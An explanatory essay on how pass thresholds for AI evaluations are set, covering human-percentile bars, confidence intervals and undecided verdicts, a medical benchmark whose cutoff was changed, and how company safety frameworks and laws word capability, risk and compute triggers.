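Morris and colleagues (2024) built human percentiles into a general scale in *Levels of AGI*. As *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) explains, they rate AI systems on two axes, performance and generality, and treat progress as a continuum instead of looking for one threshold. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) restates the percentiles for three of the levels:

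| Level | At least this percentile of skilled adults |
|---|---|
| Competent | 50th |
| Expert | 90th |
| Virtuoso | 99th |

The level below these, "Emerging", is for systems about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better, and the level above them, "Superhuman", is for systems that outperform everyone. A system can have a high level in one narrow area. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue counts as a narrow Virtuoso.

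Comparing a system with "skilled adults" sets a higher bar than it may seem, because the group includes only people who have the skill being tested. These are programmers for a programming task and people who can translate for a translation task, which excludes anyone who speaks only one language. A general system is therefore compared with a different group on each task, and few people belong to all of them.

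To qualify as general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks. Even people who have every skill in question would often fail this test. If results on five tasks were independent, an adult chosen at random from those skilled at all five would have a 50 percent chance of reaching the 50th percentile on at least three. The chance would be 0.9 percent for the 90th percentile and about one in 100,000 for the 99th. If the results were perfectly correlated, the chances would be 50, 10 and 1 percent. Real people fall between these two cases, so fewer than one in ten people skilled at all the tasks would reach the 90th percentile, the "Expert" level, on most of them.

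The word "most" could also mean 51 percent of tasks or 90 percent, and someone has to choose which tasks to list. As with any majority rule, splitting one task into several can change the verdict. A system could also fail every task that a particular employer cares about and still do well on most of the others.

Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, defines artificial general intelligence as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he concluded that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. Eight days later, Epoch reported that the same model couldn't meet Epoch's employee standard on a single task. Mollick's definition uses "most" twice, which leaves room for exceptions, and it explicitly excludes most jobs because using a computer is only one part of them.

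### Human bars or absolute ones

The alternative to a threshold based on human performance is an absolute one, which states what the result must achieve. For example, a program must pass certain tests, or a translation must contain no error that changes the meaning.

Basing a pass threshold on human performance makes scores easier to understand. Few readers know whether 60 percent on an unfamiliar test is good, but knowing that specialists get 65 percent helps them judge. A human threshold also suits decisions in which an AI would replace or assist someone. An employer choosing between a model and a freelancer needs to know which does better work for the money. A standard of flawless work would be misleading here, because people make mistakes too. In safety testing, the relevant comparison may be between novices with and without a model's help.

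The main weakness of thresholds based on human performance, as the bar exam shows, is that human groups vary. They also change over time. If professionals now use AI for their own work, the human threshold may rise, and a model could rank lower against people without getting worse. An absolute threshold stays fixed, so it is better for measuring progress over several years. It is also the only option for tasks that people can't do.

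AI abilities are uneven, so a test score is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's. Someone who does well on the bar exam can probably also keep track of a case for months and notice when a client is confused, but a model with the same score may not be able to do either.

The time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. METR's time horizons depend on success rates falling as tasks get longer, and in software they generally do. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on tasks that had taken professionals longer. Models could produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also found that success varied fairly little with task length across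 more than 6,000 text-based work tasks.

Absolute bars for complex work are often based on a human standard. Mertens and colleagues used a bar closer to an absolute one. Experienced workers judged whether a model's output was at least minimally acceptable without human editing, so the model did not have to match a particular colleague. But the workers presumably based their judgments on what they expect from people. Epoch's rubric is similar, since it is a fixed list of requirements drawn from the standards for Epoch's employees.

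An absolute threshold is usually better when the result can be checked directly. If a model writes code that breaks into a well-defended server, it doesn't matter whether the median security engineer could have done the same. When quality is a matter of judgement, as with a logo or a research plan, a comparison with people is hard to avoid, and evaluators should specify which people they mean. "As good as the freelancer a client paid $200" is more useful than "human-level" because readers can decide whether that freelancer is the right comparison.

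## Cutoffs, sampling error and verdicts near the line

The invented model got 139 of 200 questions right, so with a cutoff of 70 percent it fails the average rule by one question. On a different set of 200 questions of the same kind, it might have got 145 right and passed. Statisticians call this variation sampling error.

A confidence interval is a range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with a score. Evaluators usually calculate it at the 95 percent level. If they repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate, meaning the share it would get right across all questions of that kind. For a score s on n questions, a simple version is

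s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

which gives 69.5 percent plus or minus 6.4 points. The Wilson method, a refinement that works better near 0 and 100 percent, gives 62.8 to 75.5 percent. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many questions.

### Three ways to use an interval

Many evaluators ignore the interval and pass a model if its score reaches the cutoff. A stricter rule passes it only if the whole interval is above the cutoff, and fails it otherwise. Evaluators can also allow a third verdict: the model passes if the whole interval is above the cutoff, fails if the whole interval is below, and is undecided if the interval crosses it. For the invented model's average, the verdicts are:

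| Cutoff | Score must reach it | Whole interval must clear it | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | pass | pass | pass |
| 65% | pass | fail | undecided |
| 70% | fail | fail | undecided |
| 75% | fail | fail | undecided |
| 80% | fail | fail | fail |

Requiring the whole interval to clear the cutoff prevents most false positives. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents whose results vary between runs, includes a short proof. A model whose true success rate is below the cutoff can pass only if the interval misses that rate, and a 95 percent interval misses it at most 5 percent of the time. Suppose the cutoff is 70 percent and a model's true rate is 68 percent. On 200 questions, the model would pass about 30 percent of the time if only the score counted, but less than 1 percent if the whole interval had to clear the cutoff.

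The stricter rule produces more false negatives. A model with a true rate of 75 percent would pass about 96 percent of the time if judged on its score alone, but only about a third of the time under the stricter rule. Small tests make this worse. A model that gets 16 of 20 questions right has an interval of 58 to 92 percent, so it would fail a cutoff of 60 percent despite scoring 80, because the lower end of the interval is below the cutoff. The main argument for an undecided verdict is that a fail here would treat a short test as evidence of a weak model.

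The third verdict can treat the two sides of the threshold differently. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a study of a model that chooses among options, passes a result if the whole interval is on the safe side of the threshold, but fails it if the score itself is on the wrong side. Under this rule, the invented model is undecided at 65 and fails at 70. The study also reports how far each threshold could move before its verdict changed, so readers can see which verdicts are fragile.

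Evaluators still need a rule for what happens after an undecided verdict. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, accepts a claim that failures are rare only if the upper end of the interval is at or below a preset maximum. Otherwise the claim is "unresolved", which does not count as safe. An unresolved claim about a severe or irreversible harm blocks unrestricted deployment.

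A strict limit on the failure rate requires many trials, even if the system never fails during the test. A system with failure rate r has a probability of (1 − r)^n of completing n independent trials without a failure. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below r, the test needs enough trials without a failure to bring this probability to 5 percent or less. That takes 29 trials for a limit of 10 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent.

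Adding more questions doesn't always help. If the invented model kept scoring 69.5 percent, it would take about 32,000 questions to put its whole interval below 70. Few decisions could depend on a half-point difference, so it makes more sense to report that the model is at the cutoff.

The right interval also depends on what the claim is about. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of statistical guidance, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. If the invented model gave the same answers every time, its accuracy on these 200 questions would be exactly 69.5 percent, below the 70 percent cutoff. The interval of 62.8 to 75.5 applies to the wider claim, which is usually the one people care about. NIST found that two models can differ clearly on a fixed set of questions without differing clearly on the wider set.

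### How AusClinBench lost its verdict

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the state subsidises and which vaccines it funds. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote the 142 questions and their answer keys alone. Five questions on which the guidelines give no instruction were scored separately, leaving 137.

On 10 July 2026, before running any model, Epstein wrote down a rule with three possible verdicts. Models would fail if the leading model's whole interval was below 90 percent and pass if it was above. If the interval included 90 percent, the test would need more questions. He tested ten models that month, and the leader's whole interval was below 90 percent, so the verdict was that frontier models measurably failed.

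In September, Epstein added fifteen models and fixed eleven questions on which the scoring program had marked right answers wrong because of their wording, such as "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb". Adding a list of options to nine of these questions raised every model's score by 0.3 to 4.8 points, although the lists may also have made the questions easier. One of the new models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, now has 127 of 137 answers right, or 92.7 percent, with an interval of 87.1 to 96.0. Epstein withdrew the verdict that models fail.

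The July models would still fail with the corrected scoring. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, scores 82.2 percent, and its interval has an upper bound of 87.8. The claim about "frontier models" held for less than two months because it depended on whichever model was in the lead.

On 7 September, after seeing results from the revised test, Epstein raised the cutoff from 90 to 95 percent. He argued that an error rate of one in ten is too high for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. GPT-6 Astra Pro's interval crosses both cutoffs, so the verdict is undecided either way. With other scores, the change would have mattered:

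| Right answers (of 137) | Cutoff 90% | Cutoff 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 116 or fewer | fail | fail |
| 117 to 125 | undecided | fail |
| 126 to 130 | undecided | undecided |
| 131 to 135 | pass | undecided |
| 136 or 137 | pass | pass |

GPT-6 Astra Pro scored only two answers above the range where the new cutoff would have changed an undecided verdict to a fail. Epstein discloses that a "models fail" verdict would have kept the project going and that his consultancy could benefit from the benchmark's visibility. His clinical argument for 95 percent may well be right, but it doesn't depend on the results, so he could have made it in July.

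The verdict also depends on the answer keys. One key, on how long to treat a teenager after acute rheumatic fever, came from a 2017 article that a 2020 guideline had superseded. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer and were marked wrong. Correcting the key in October raised GPT-6 Astra Pro from 126 right answers to 127. If one of its other answers was marked right because of a wrong key, its interval would be 86.2 to 95.5 and the verdict would still be undecided. If two were, the interval would be 85.3 to 94.9 and the verdict would be that models fail. Independent doctors have not yet reviewed the keys.

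A confidence interval doesn't cover mistakes of this kind, and these intervals don't cover variation between runs either. When Epstein ran one model twice in the same way, 2.8 percent of its results differed, or about four questions in 137, though changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

If GPT-6 Astra Pro kept scoring 92.7 percent, about 350 questions would be enough to put its whole interval below 95. Before the rheumatic fever correction, the figure was about 205. The correction changed only one answer, but it reduced the distance between the score and the cutoff from 3.0 to 2.3 points, and the number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of that distance. With about 475 questions and the same score, the whole interval would lie between 90 and 95, so the model would pass at a cutoff of 90 and fail at 95.

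If evaluators keep adding questions until they reach a verdict, each new look at the data is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate, and Epstein set no maximum number of questions. The leader also has the highest of 28 uncertain scores, so luck is more likely to have raised its score than lowered it.

### Pass rates change more than rankings

A claim that a model can do something needs a cutoff, but a claim that one model does it better than another often holds even when the cutoff changes. On the rebuilt ImageNet collection, for example, models scored lower but their ranking stayed the same.

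*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 77 everyday digital tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. An AI judge scored each part of the result from 1 to 5. An agent passed a task if its weighted total reached 85 percent and no part scored below 3. Huang and colleagues then applied other cutoffs to the same 1,463 runs by 19 combinations of model, software and settings. The last column gives the correlation between the ranking at each cutoff and the ranking at 85 percent, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

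| Cutoff | Runs that pass | Highest pass rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 0.97 |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 0.98 |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% (Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1) | 1 |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% (Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 0.94 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 15.6% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 0.87 |

The claim that Opus 5.5 can usually complete everyday digital tasks is true at a cutoff of 75 but false at 95, where the model passes only 12 percent. Opus 5.5 completes more of these tasks than GPT-5.5 at all five cutoffs. The minimum score for each part mattered little, since removing it would have let only five more runs pass at a cutoff of 85.

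Comparisons between close competitors are less stable when the cutoff changes. With a cutoff of 75, GPT-6 Sol passed 71 percent of tasks at medium reasoning effort and 62 percent at high effort. With a cutoff of 85, it passed 29 percent at medium effort and 39 percent at high effort. Whether extra reasoning appears to help therefore depends on the cutoff, even though the runs are the same.

Comparing models also requires enough questions. In AusClinBench, only 155 of 378 pairs of models had intervals that did not overlap. The top five models tested through the same service scored between 82.2 and 92.7 percent, and no two of them were clearly different. Comparing models question by question, which can be more sensitive, separated 154 pairs but did not separate any of the top five from each other.

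Conclusions about a method can also hold when the threshold changes. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to predict, before answering, whether they could solve a question or should pass it to a stronger model. They counted a maths question as solvable if the model got it right at least once in five attempts. They then varied the number of attempts and the number of right answers required.

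They scored the predictions with macro F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives equal weight to recognising solvable and unsolvable questions. The score ranged from 0.78 to 0.82 as the number of attempts changed, and was 0.83 when three of five attempts had to be right. Untrained models from the same Qwen3 family scored about 0.5 on maths, so training improved the score by much more than the threshold changed it.

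The threshold can still change which questions count as solvable. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a question on each attempt, it has a 67 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts but only a 6 percent chance of three or more. Yang and colleagues accordingly describe each threshold as defining a different capability target. They found that models can learn to predict success under several such definitions.

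### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A cutoff is informative only if the test can distinguish models just above it from models just below it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a test saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the test allows. A test isn't necessarily saturated when models match human performance, because their scores may still differ measurably.

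On a saturated test, a narrow confidence interval around the score can cover a wide range of abilities, because a large gain in ability adds very little to a score near the top. With 200 questions, the interval extends about 7 points either side of a score of 50 percent but only about 3 points either side of 95 percent. Yet if all questions are equally hard and success follows the usual S-shaped curve of item response theory, the range of abilities compatible with a score is 2.3 times as wide at 95 percent as at 50 percent, and five times as wide at 99 percent.

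Faulty questions matter more when the cutoff is high. With a cutoff of 98 percent on 200 questions, five wrong answer keys would make a perfect model fail. Lowering the cutoff to 60 percent would avoid this, but every strong model would then pass, and the test would not show the limits of their ability.

The same questions can be saturated for one capability and useful for another. When Epstein added the text of the relevant rule to each question, every model scored at least 90 percent and the best made no errors. The questions still distinguish models that know the rules from models that don't when the text is left out, but they barely rank the best models at applying a rule they have been given.

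At the other extreme, if nearly every model fails, the test can't show which ones are close to passing. A high cutoff can cause this problem in an otherwise useful test. With a 95 percent cutoff on EverydayBench, Fable 5.1 passed 12 of 77 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 10 and Opus 5.5 passed 9, so their order depends on a few tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check a test's difficulty before choosing it, and to calculate whether it has enough questions to detect the differences they are looking for.

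### Fixing the cutoff before the results

People who choose a cutoff after seeing the scores may favour the verdict they want without meaning to. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that researchers who study AI behaviour should publish their hypotheses, methods and decision rules before collecting data. Many psychologists now do this, after many findings in their field failed to hold up. In one large project, 97 percent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the repeat studies did.

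Vaccaro thinks the danger is greater with AI, because running another version of an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, rather than taking weeks and requiring new volunteers. She simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. The versions differed in details such as the model, the wording and the treatment of extreme answers. A researcher could conclude that language models show strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, depending on which versions they reported. She wants researchers to disclose the rule they settled on and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

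Pass criteria written in words are especially easy to adjust. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes how evaluators can quietly relax a criterion after it gives an inconvenient result. The researchers stored their full specification in a public-style version history before generating any data, so that any later change would be visible.

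A cutoff has to suit the decision at stake as well as being fixed early. Gekker and colleagues add that experts should be able to apply it to the results without a new argument. Their example concerns an employee who uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, and they set the threshold at code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10 percent of the time.

Evaluators sometimes discover only afterwards that they chose a cutoff badly, perhaps because the test was much easier than they expected. They should then publish the verdicts under both the old and new cutoffs and explain the change. Epstein did this, so readers can tell that raising the cutoff did not produce his current verdict.

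### Twelve verdicts on the same answers

The table applies three ways of combining subcategories to the invented model's raw and guessing-corrected scores, with cutoffs of 60 and 70 percent. The verdicts depend only on the scores, not the intervals.

| Rule | Raw, 60% | Raw, 70% | Corrected, 60% | Corrected, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subcategories | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Majority | pass | pass | pass | fail |
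| Average | pass | fail | fail | fail |

The model passes in four of the twelve combinations. The two middle columns match because a corrected score of 60 corresponds to a raw score of 70 on four-option questions. That leaves nine different rules, and the model passes under three of them.

Most of these verdicts become less certain when intervals are included, because each subcategory has only 40 questions and so its interval is wide. C, for example, scores 75 percent, with an interval of 59.8 to 85.8. In the next table, the model passes the majority rule if at least three subcategories have intervals wholly above the cutoff, and fails it if at least three have intervals wholly below. It fails the all-subcategory rule if any subcategory's interval is wholly below the cutoff.

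| Rule | Raw, 60% | Raw, 70% | Corrected, 60% | Corrected, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subcategories | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Majority | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Average | pass | undecided | undecided | fail |

One pass, five fails and six undecided verdicts remain. Testing the model on more questions could settle most of the undecided verdicts, but the rules would probably still disagree at a raw cutoff of 60, where the model clearly passes on average but clearly fails in subcategory E.

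## How AI companies and laws word their trigger thresholds

When a model reaches a trigger threshold, its developer must add safeguards, hold back the release or take on legal duties. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release if a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, and during development if it reaches the "Critical" level. Most of the twelve companies' policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describe dangerous levels of capability to compare with test results.

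### Capability, risk and computing power

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a weapon. A risk threshold specifies a likelihood and severity of harm, and a compute threshold specifies an amount of calculation used in training. A model can be above one threshold and below another. For example, a model that is skilled at breaking into networks may pose little risk if only a few vetted defenders can use it.

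In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because risk is what people ultimately care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use this to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

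An invented example shows how the derivation could work. Suppose a company accepts an increase of at most 1 percentage point in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. It estimates that two groups a year would attempt one with the model's help, and that 5 percent of groups that complete the technical work would go on to cause mass casualties. If the model raises a group's chance of completing the work by g, the added yearly risk is about

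2 × g × 0.05 = 0.1g

so g can be at most 10 percentage points. The company could then use a 10-point gain in a suitable test as its capability threshold.

With 20 groups a year instead of two, the limit would be 1 point. If safeguards stopped 90 percent of the two groups' attempts, no possible gain would exceed the limit. Nobody knows the number of groups to within a factor of ten, which is a good reason not to base each release decision directly on a risk estimate. But a company that never does the calculation can't explain why it set its capability threshold where it did.

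### Compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

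California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) as well as the original training run. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses 10^26. California requires developers to publish a safety framework only if they also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

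Compute is easy to check because records of chips and running time are enough to estimate it. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second reach about 10^25 operations in 30 days. Developers can also predict the total before training starts. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments would therefore take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both figures. Doubling the text would put the model above the European figure but still far below California's. A compute threshold also doesn't require anyone to choose a human bar, a number of attempts or a method of elicitation.

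But compute is a weak sign of capability because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses an example in which efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below both legal figures. Extra reasoning time or better tools can also improve a finished model without adding training compute.

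Compute is therefore better for deciding which developers must assess their models than for deciding which models are dangerous. The laws mostly use it this way, and they leave much of the assessment to the companies' own frameworks. Developers can show compliance with the EU law by signing a code of practice that requires a framework meeting certain criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fines give companies a reason to keep their triggers vague, since a precise commitment is easier to break.

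### A biological-weapons trigger, word by word

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. The baseline for that assistance is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

Each part of this wording affects whether a model meets the trigger. "Novice" means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so a model that helps only experienced virologists would not qualify. "Known" excludes the invention of new agents. "Counterfactual" means that help counts only if it goes beyond what people could get anyway. "Meaningful" describes how much help is required but gives no number. The model only has to assist, so it does not need to act autonomously.

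Anthropic's corresponding trigger covers help for people with basic technical backgrounds, and Google DeepMind's covers help for actors with low to medium resources. The Google DeepMind wording below is from the September 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm.

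| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | "novice" actors | people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | actors with low to medium resources |
| To do what | create known threats | create or obtain weapons, and deploy them | cause harm in reference scenarios |
| How much help | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "significantly help" | enough for additional expected harm |
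| How bad the harm | defined elsewhere in the framework | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | severe |

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Now imagine a trial in which people with undergraduate biology degrees try to complete a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills to making a known agent. There are four groups of 40 people, each with different tools:

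| Tools | People who finish (of 40) | Extra finishers with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools from 2021 | 2 | 11 |
| Best AI from 2023 | 5 | 8 |
| Best rival AI today | 12 | 1 |
| New model | 13 | |

OpenAI compares against 2021, so the relevant gain is from 2 to 13 people, or 27.5 percentage points. That gain looks meaningful, but two thirds of the people with the new model still failed. Someone who thinks a model "enables" novices only if most of them succeed could conclude that this one doesn't.

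Anthropic's wording covers both production and deployment, but the trial tested only production. A model might help greatly with one and little with the other, so Anthropic could reasonably consider the result undecided. Google DeepMind would need to estimate harm, which depends on how many people would try and how far they would get. In the invented risk calculation above, a gain of 27.5 points adds about 2.75 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, nearly three times the limit. With a tenth as many attempts, the added risk would be well below the limit.

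The same trial could therefore lead one company to conclude that its threshold was met, leave a second undecided, and require a third to estimate the risk before deciding. In practice, the companies would also look at other evidence and might all decide to act, but the wording of their thresholds alone doesn't ensure that.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have higher triggers, which differ more than their lower ones. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to the right equipment, it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat "without human intervention". So even with a known agent, a model that guides a novice through the work would be High, while one that does all of the work itself could be Critical.

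Anthropic's higher trigger requires a model that can stand in for a scarce specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, on a well-resourced team. Such a team might have, for example, millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes. With the model's help, the team must be able to design and deploy a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. An autonomous laboratory system that could make only a known agent might reach OpenAI's higher trigger but not Anthropic's.

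OpenAI's tests also cover less than its full category of biological and chemical threats. It prioritises biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the results as indicators for both. The tests could therefore miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology.

OpenAI may soon change these words. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI considered the framework, most of which dates from 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was now building. In *Path to Astra*, a post from 1 September, OpenAI still applied the existing framework when it placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time.

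### Which tools to compare with

In the trial, 11 more people succeeded with the model than with the tools of 2021, but only one more than with a current rival model. With 40 people per group, a difference of one could easily be luck. A company would conclude that its model adds a great deal if it measures against the tools of 2021, but almost nothing if it measures against existing AI.

A threshold that measures gains against the best AI already available can also miss a large increase made up of small steps. Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed without AI, each new model raises this by 3 percentage points over the previous best, and a company must act only if its model adds at least 5 points. After ten models, 35 percent of novices would succeed, but no company would have had to act. If gains were measured against novices without AI, the second model would have met the threshold with a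 gain of 6 points.

Stelling and colleagues criticise companies that measure risk relative to competitors, because this could let standards weaken across the industry. Each company could truthfully report that it had added little risk, even as the total risk from all of them grew.

OpenAI's trigger avoids this problem by fixing its baseline in 2021. Its triggers for AI that speeds up AI research also use a fixed date, 2024. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the framework also lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had changed and that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than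 the other developer's.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's release can raise the danger in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If a novice can get the same help from a rival's model that lacks safeguards, OpenAI's refusal to give it protects fewer people.

Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer paused to build protections while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In 2026 Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. It has also made some commitments that depend on competitors doing the same. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears had not arisen when it made the change.

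Anthropic's higher biological trigger has a fixed comparison date. The test is whether a team would need a rare specialist in a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023". The lower trigger has no stated comparison date. At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, competitors affect how the company responds to a dangerous capability more than whether it counts the capability as present.

Keeping those two decisions apart seems right. Rivals' models affect how much good a company can do by withholding its own, but they don't change whether that model can help a novice make a weapon. A fixed baseline keeps that finding on record even when the company then decides to relax its safeguards, while a moving baseline hides that decision in the measurement.

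Researchers can't easily recreate the conditions of a fixed baseline year such as 2021, because search engines now show AI-written answers and people have learned from chatbots. Also, once most new models far exceed a fixed baseline, the trigger no longer distinguishes between them. It can still require safeguards for all of them, but a company then needs a higher level, such as OpenAI's Critical, to show when those safeguards are no longer enough.

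### Thresholds that give early warning

A developer that tests a model only every few months could find that the model passed a critical level weeks earlier. Google DeepMind therefore designed early-warning tests with alert thresholds below the critical level. Reaching an alert threshold means a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

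How far below the alert should be depends on how fast models improve, how often someone tests them and how precise the test is. One way to calculate it is

alert threshold = critical score − (improvement per month × months between tests) − margin for error

Suppose a score of 80 percent corresponds to the critical level, scores rise by up to 4 points a month, and the developer tests every three months. Scores could rise 12 points between tests, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 68. Allowing for sampling error of about 6 points on a 200-question test lowers it to 62. With the same allowance, the threshold could be 70 if the developer tested every month, but would have to be 50 if scores rose twice as fast and testing stayed at every three months.

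A low alert threshold produces more false alarms, but they do less harm than a false alarm at the critical level would, because the company can respond first by testing more closely and preparing safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that it applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added another kind of level, the tracked capability level, in certain domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls these levels an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

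OpenAI uses what it calls indicative thresholds, which are test scores, chosen beforehand, that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. A score above the threshold isn't conclusive, because an internal group of leaders also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests were. The group can decide that the model has crossed the level, that it hasn't, or that it needs deeper study. Company leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations. OpenAI treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score isn't conclusive either.

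A purely numerical trigger leaves less room for judgement. In METR's template, *Pre Frontier Safety Framework*, a model stays below the general capability threshold only if it scores under a listed figure on every benchmark. The figures are deliberately set below the best results from an earlier date.

This rule is the reverse of the all-subcategory rule, and adding benchmarks makes it more sensitive. If a model whose true performance is below the threshold has a 10 percent chance of exceeding each of five figures by luck, and the results are independent, it has a 41 percent chance of exceeding at least one and setting off the trigger. That may be acceptable for a rule meant to prompt closer testing. The greater weakness is that the benchmarks are, in the template's terms, only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities, so an outsider who confirms that a model exceeded a figure still has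 to work out what the result shows about those capabilities.

### How precise the companies' triggers are

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the software company Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent.

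The companies did especially poorly at defining how much risk they will accept. All twelve scored below 25 percent on this, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues want each company to specify a tolerable probability and severity of harm, and then to pair measurable signs of danger with measurable standards for the safeguards. A reader could then work out in advance what the company would have to do after a given test result. They also cite earlier research that found unclear threshold definitions and too little consistency between companies.

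These percentages are weighted averages, so good governance can offset a vague trigger, and a score of 34 percent doesn't mean that a third of a company's safety measures work. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. They acknowledge that scoring involved judgement and that companies may do more or less than they write. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since changed their frameworks.

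The vagueness is partly deliberate. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe, and admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. This fairly reflects the state of the science, since a number chosen too early might measure the wrong thing. But a company could publish a provisional number with its reasons and revise it openly, as Epstein did with his medical benchmark.

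For this reason, Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Until then, the company that wants to release a model also interprets the threshold wording that could delay the release.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared threshold

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future*, a company post of 30 November 2026, that competing developers agree on common limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor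 what models do.

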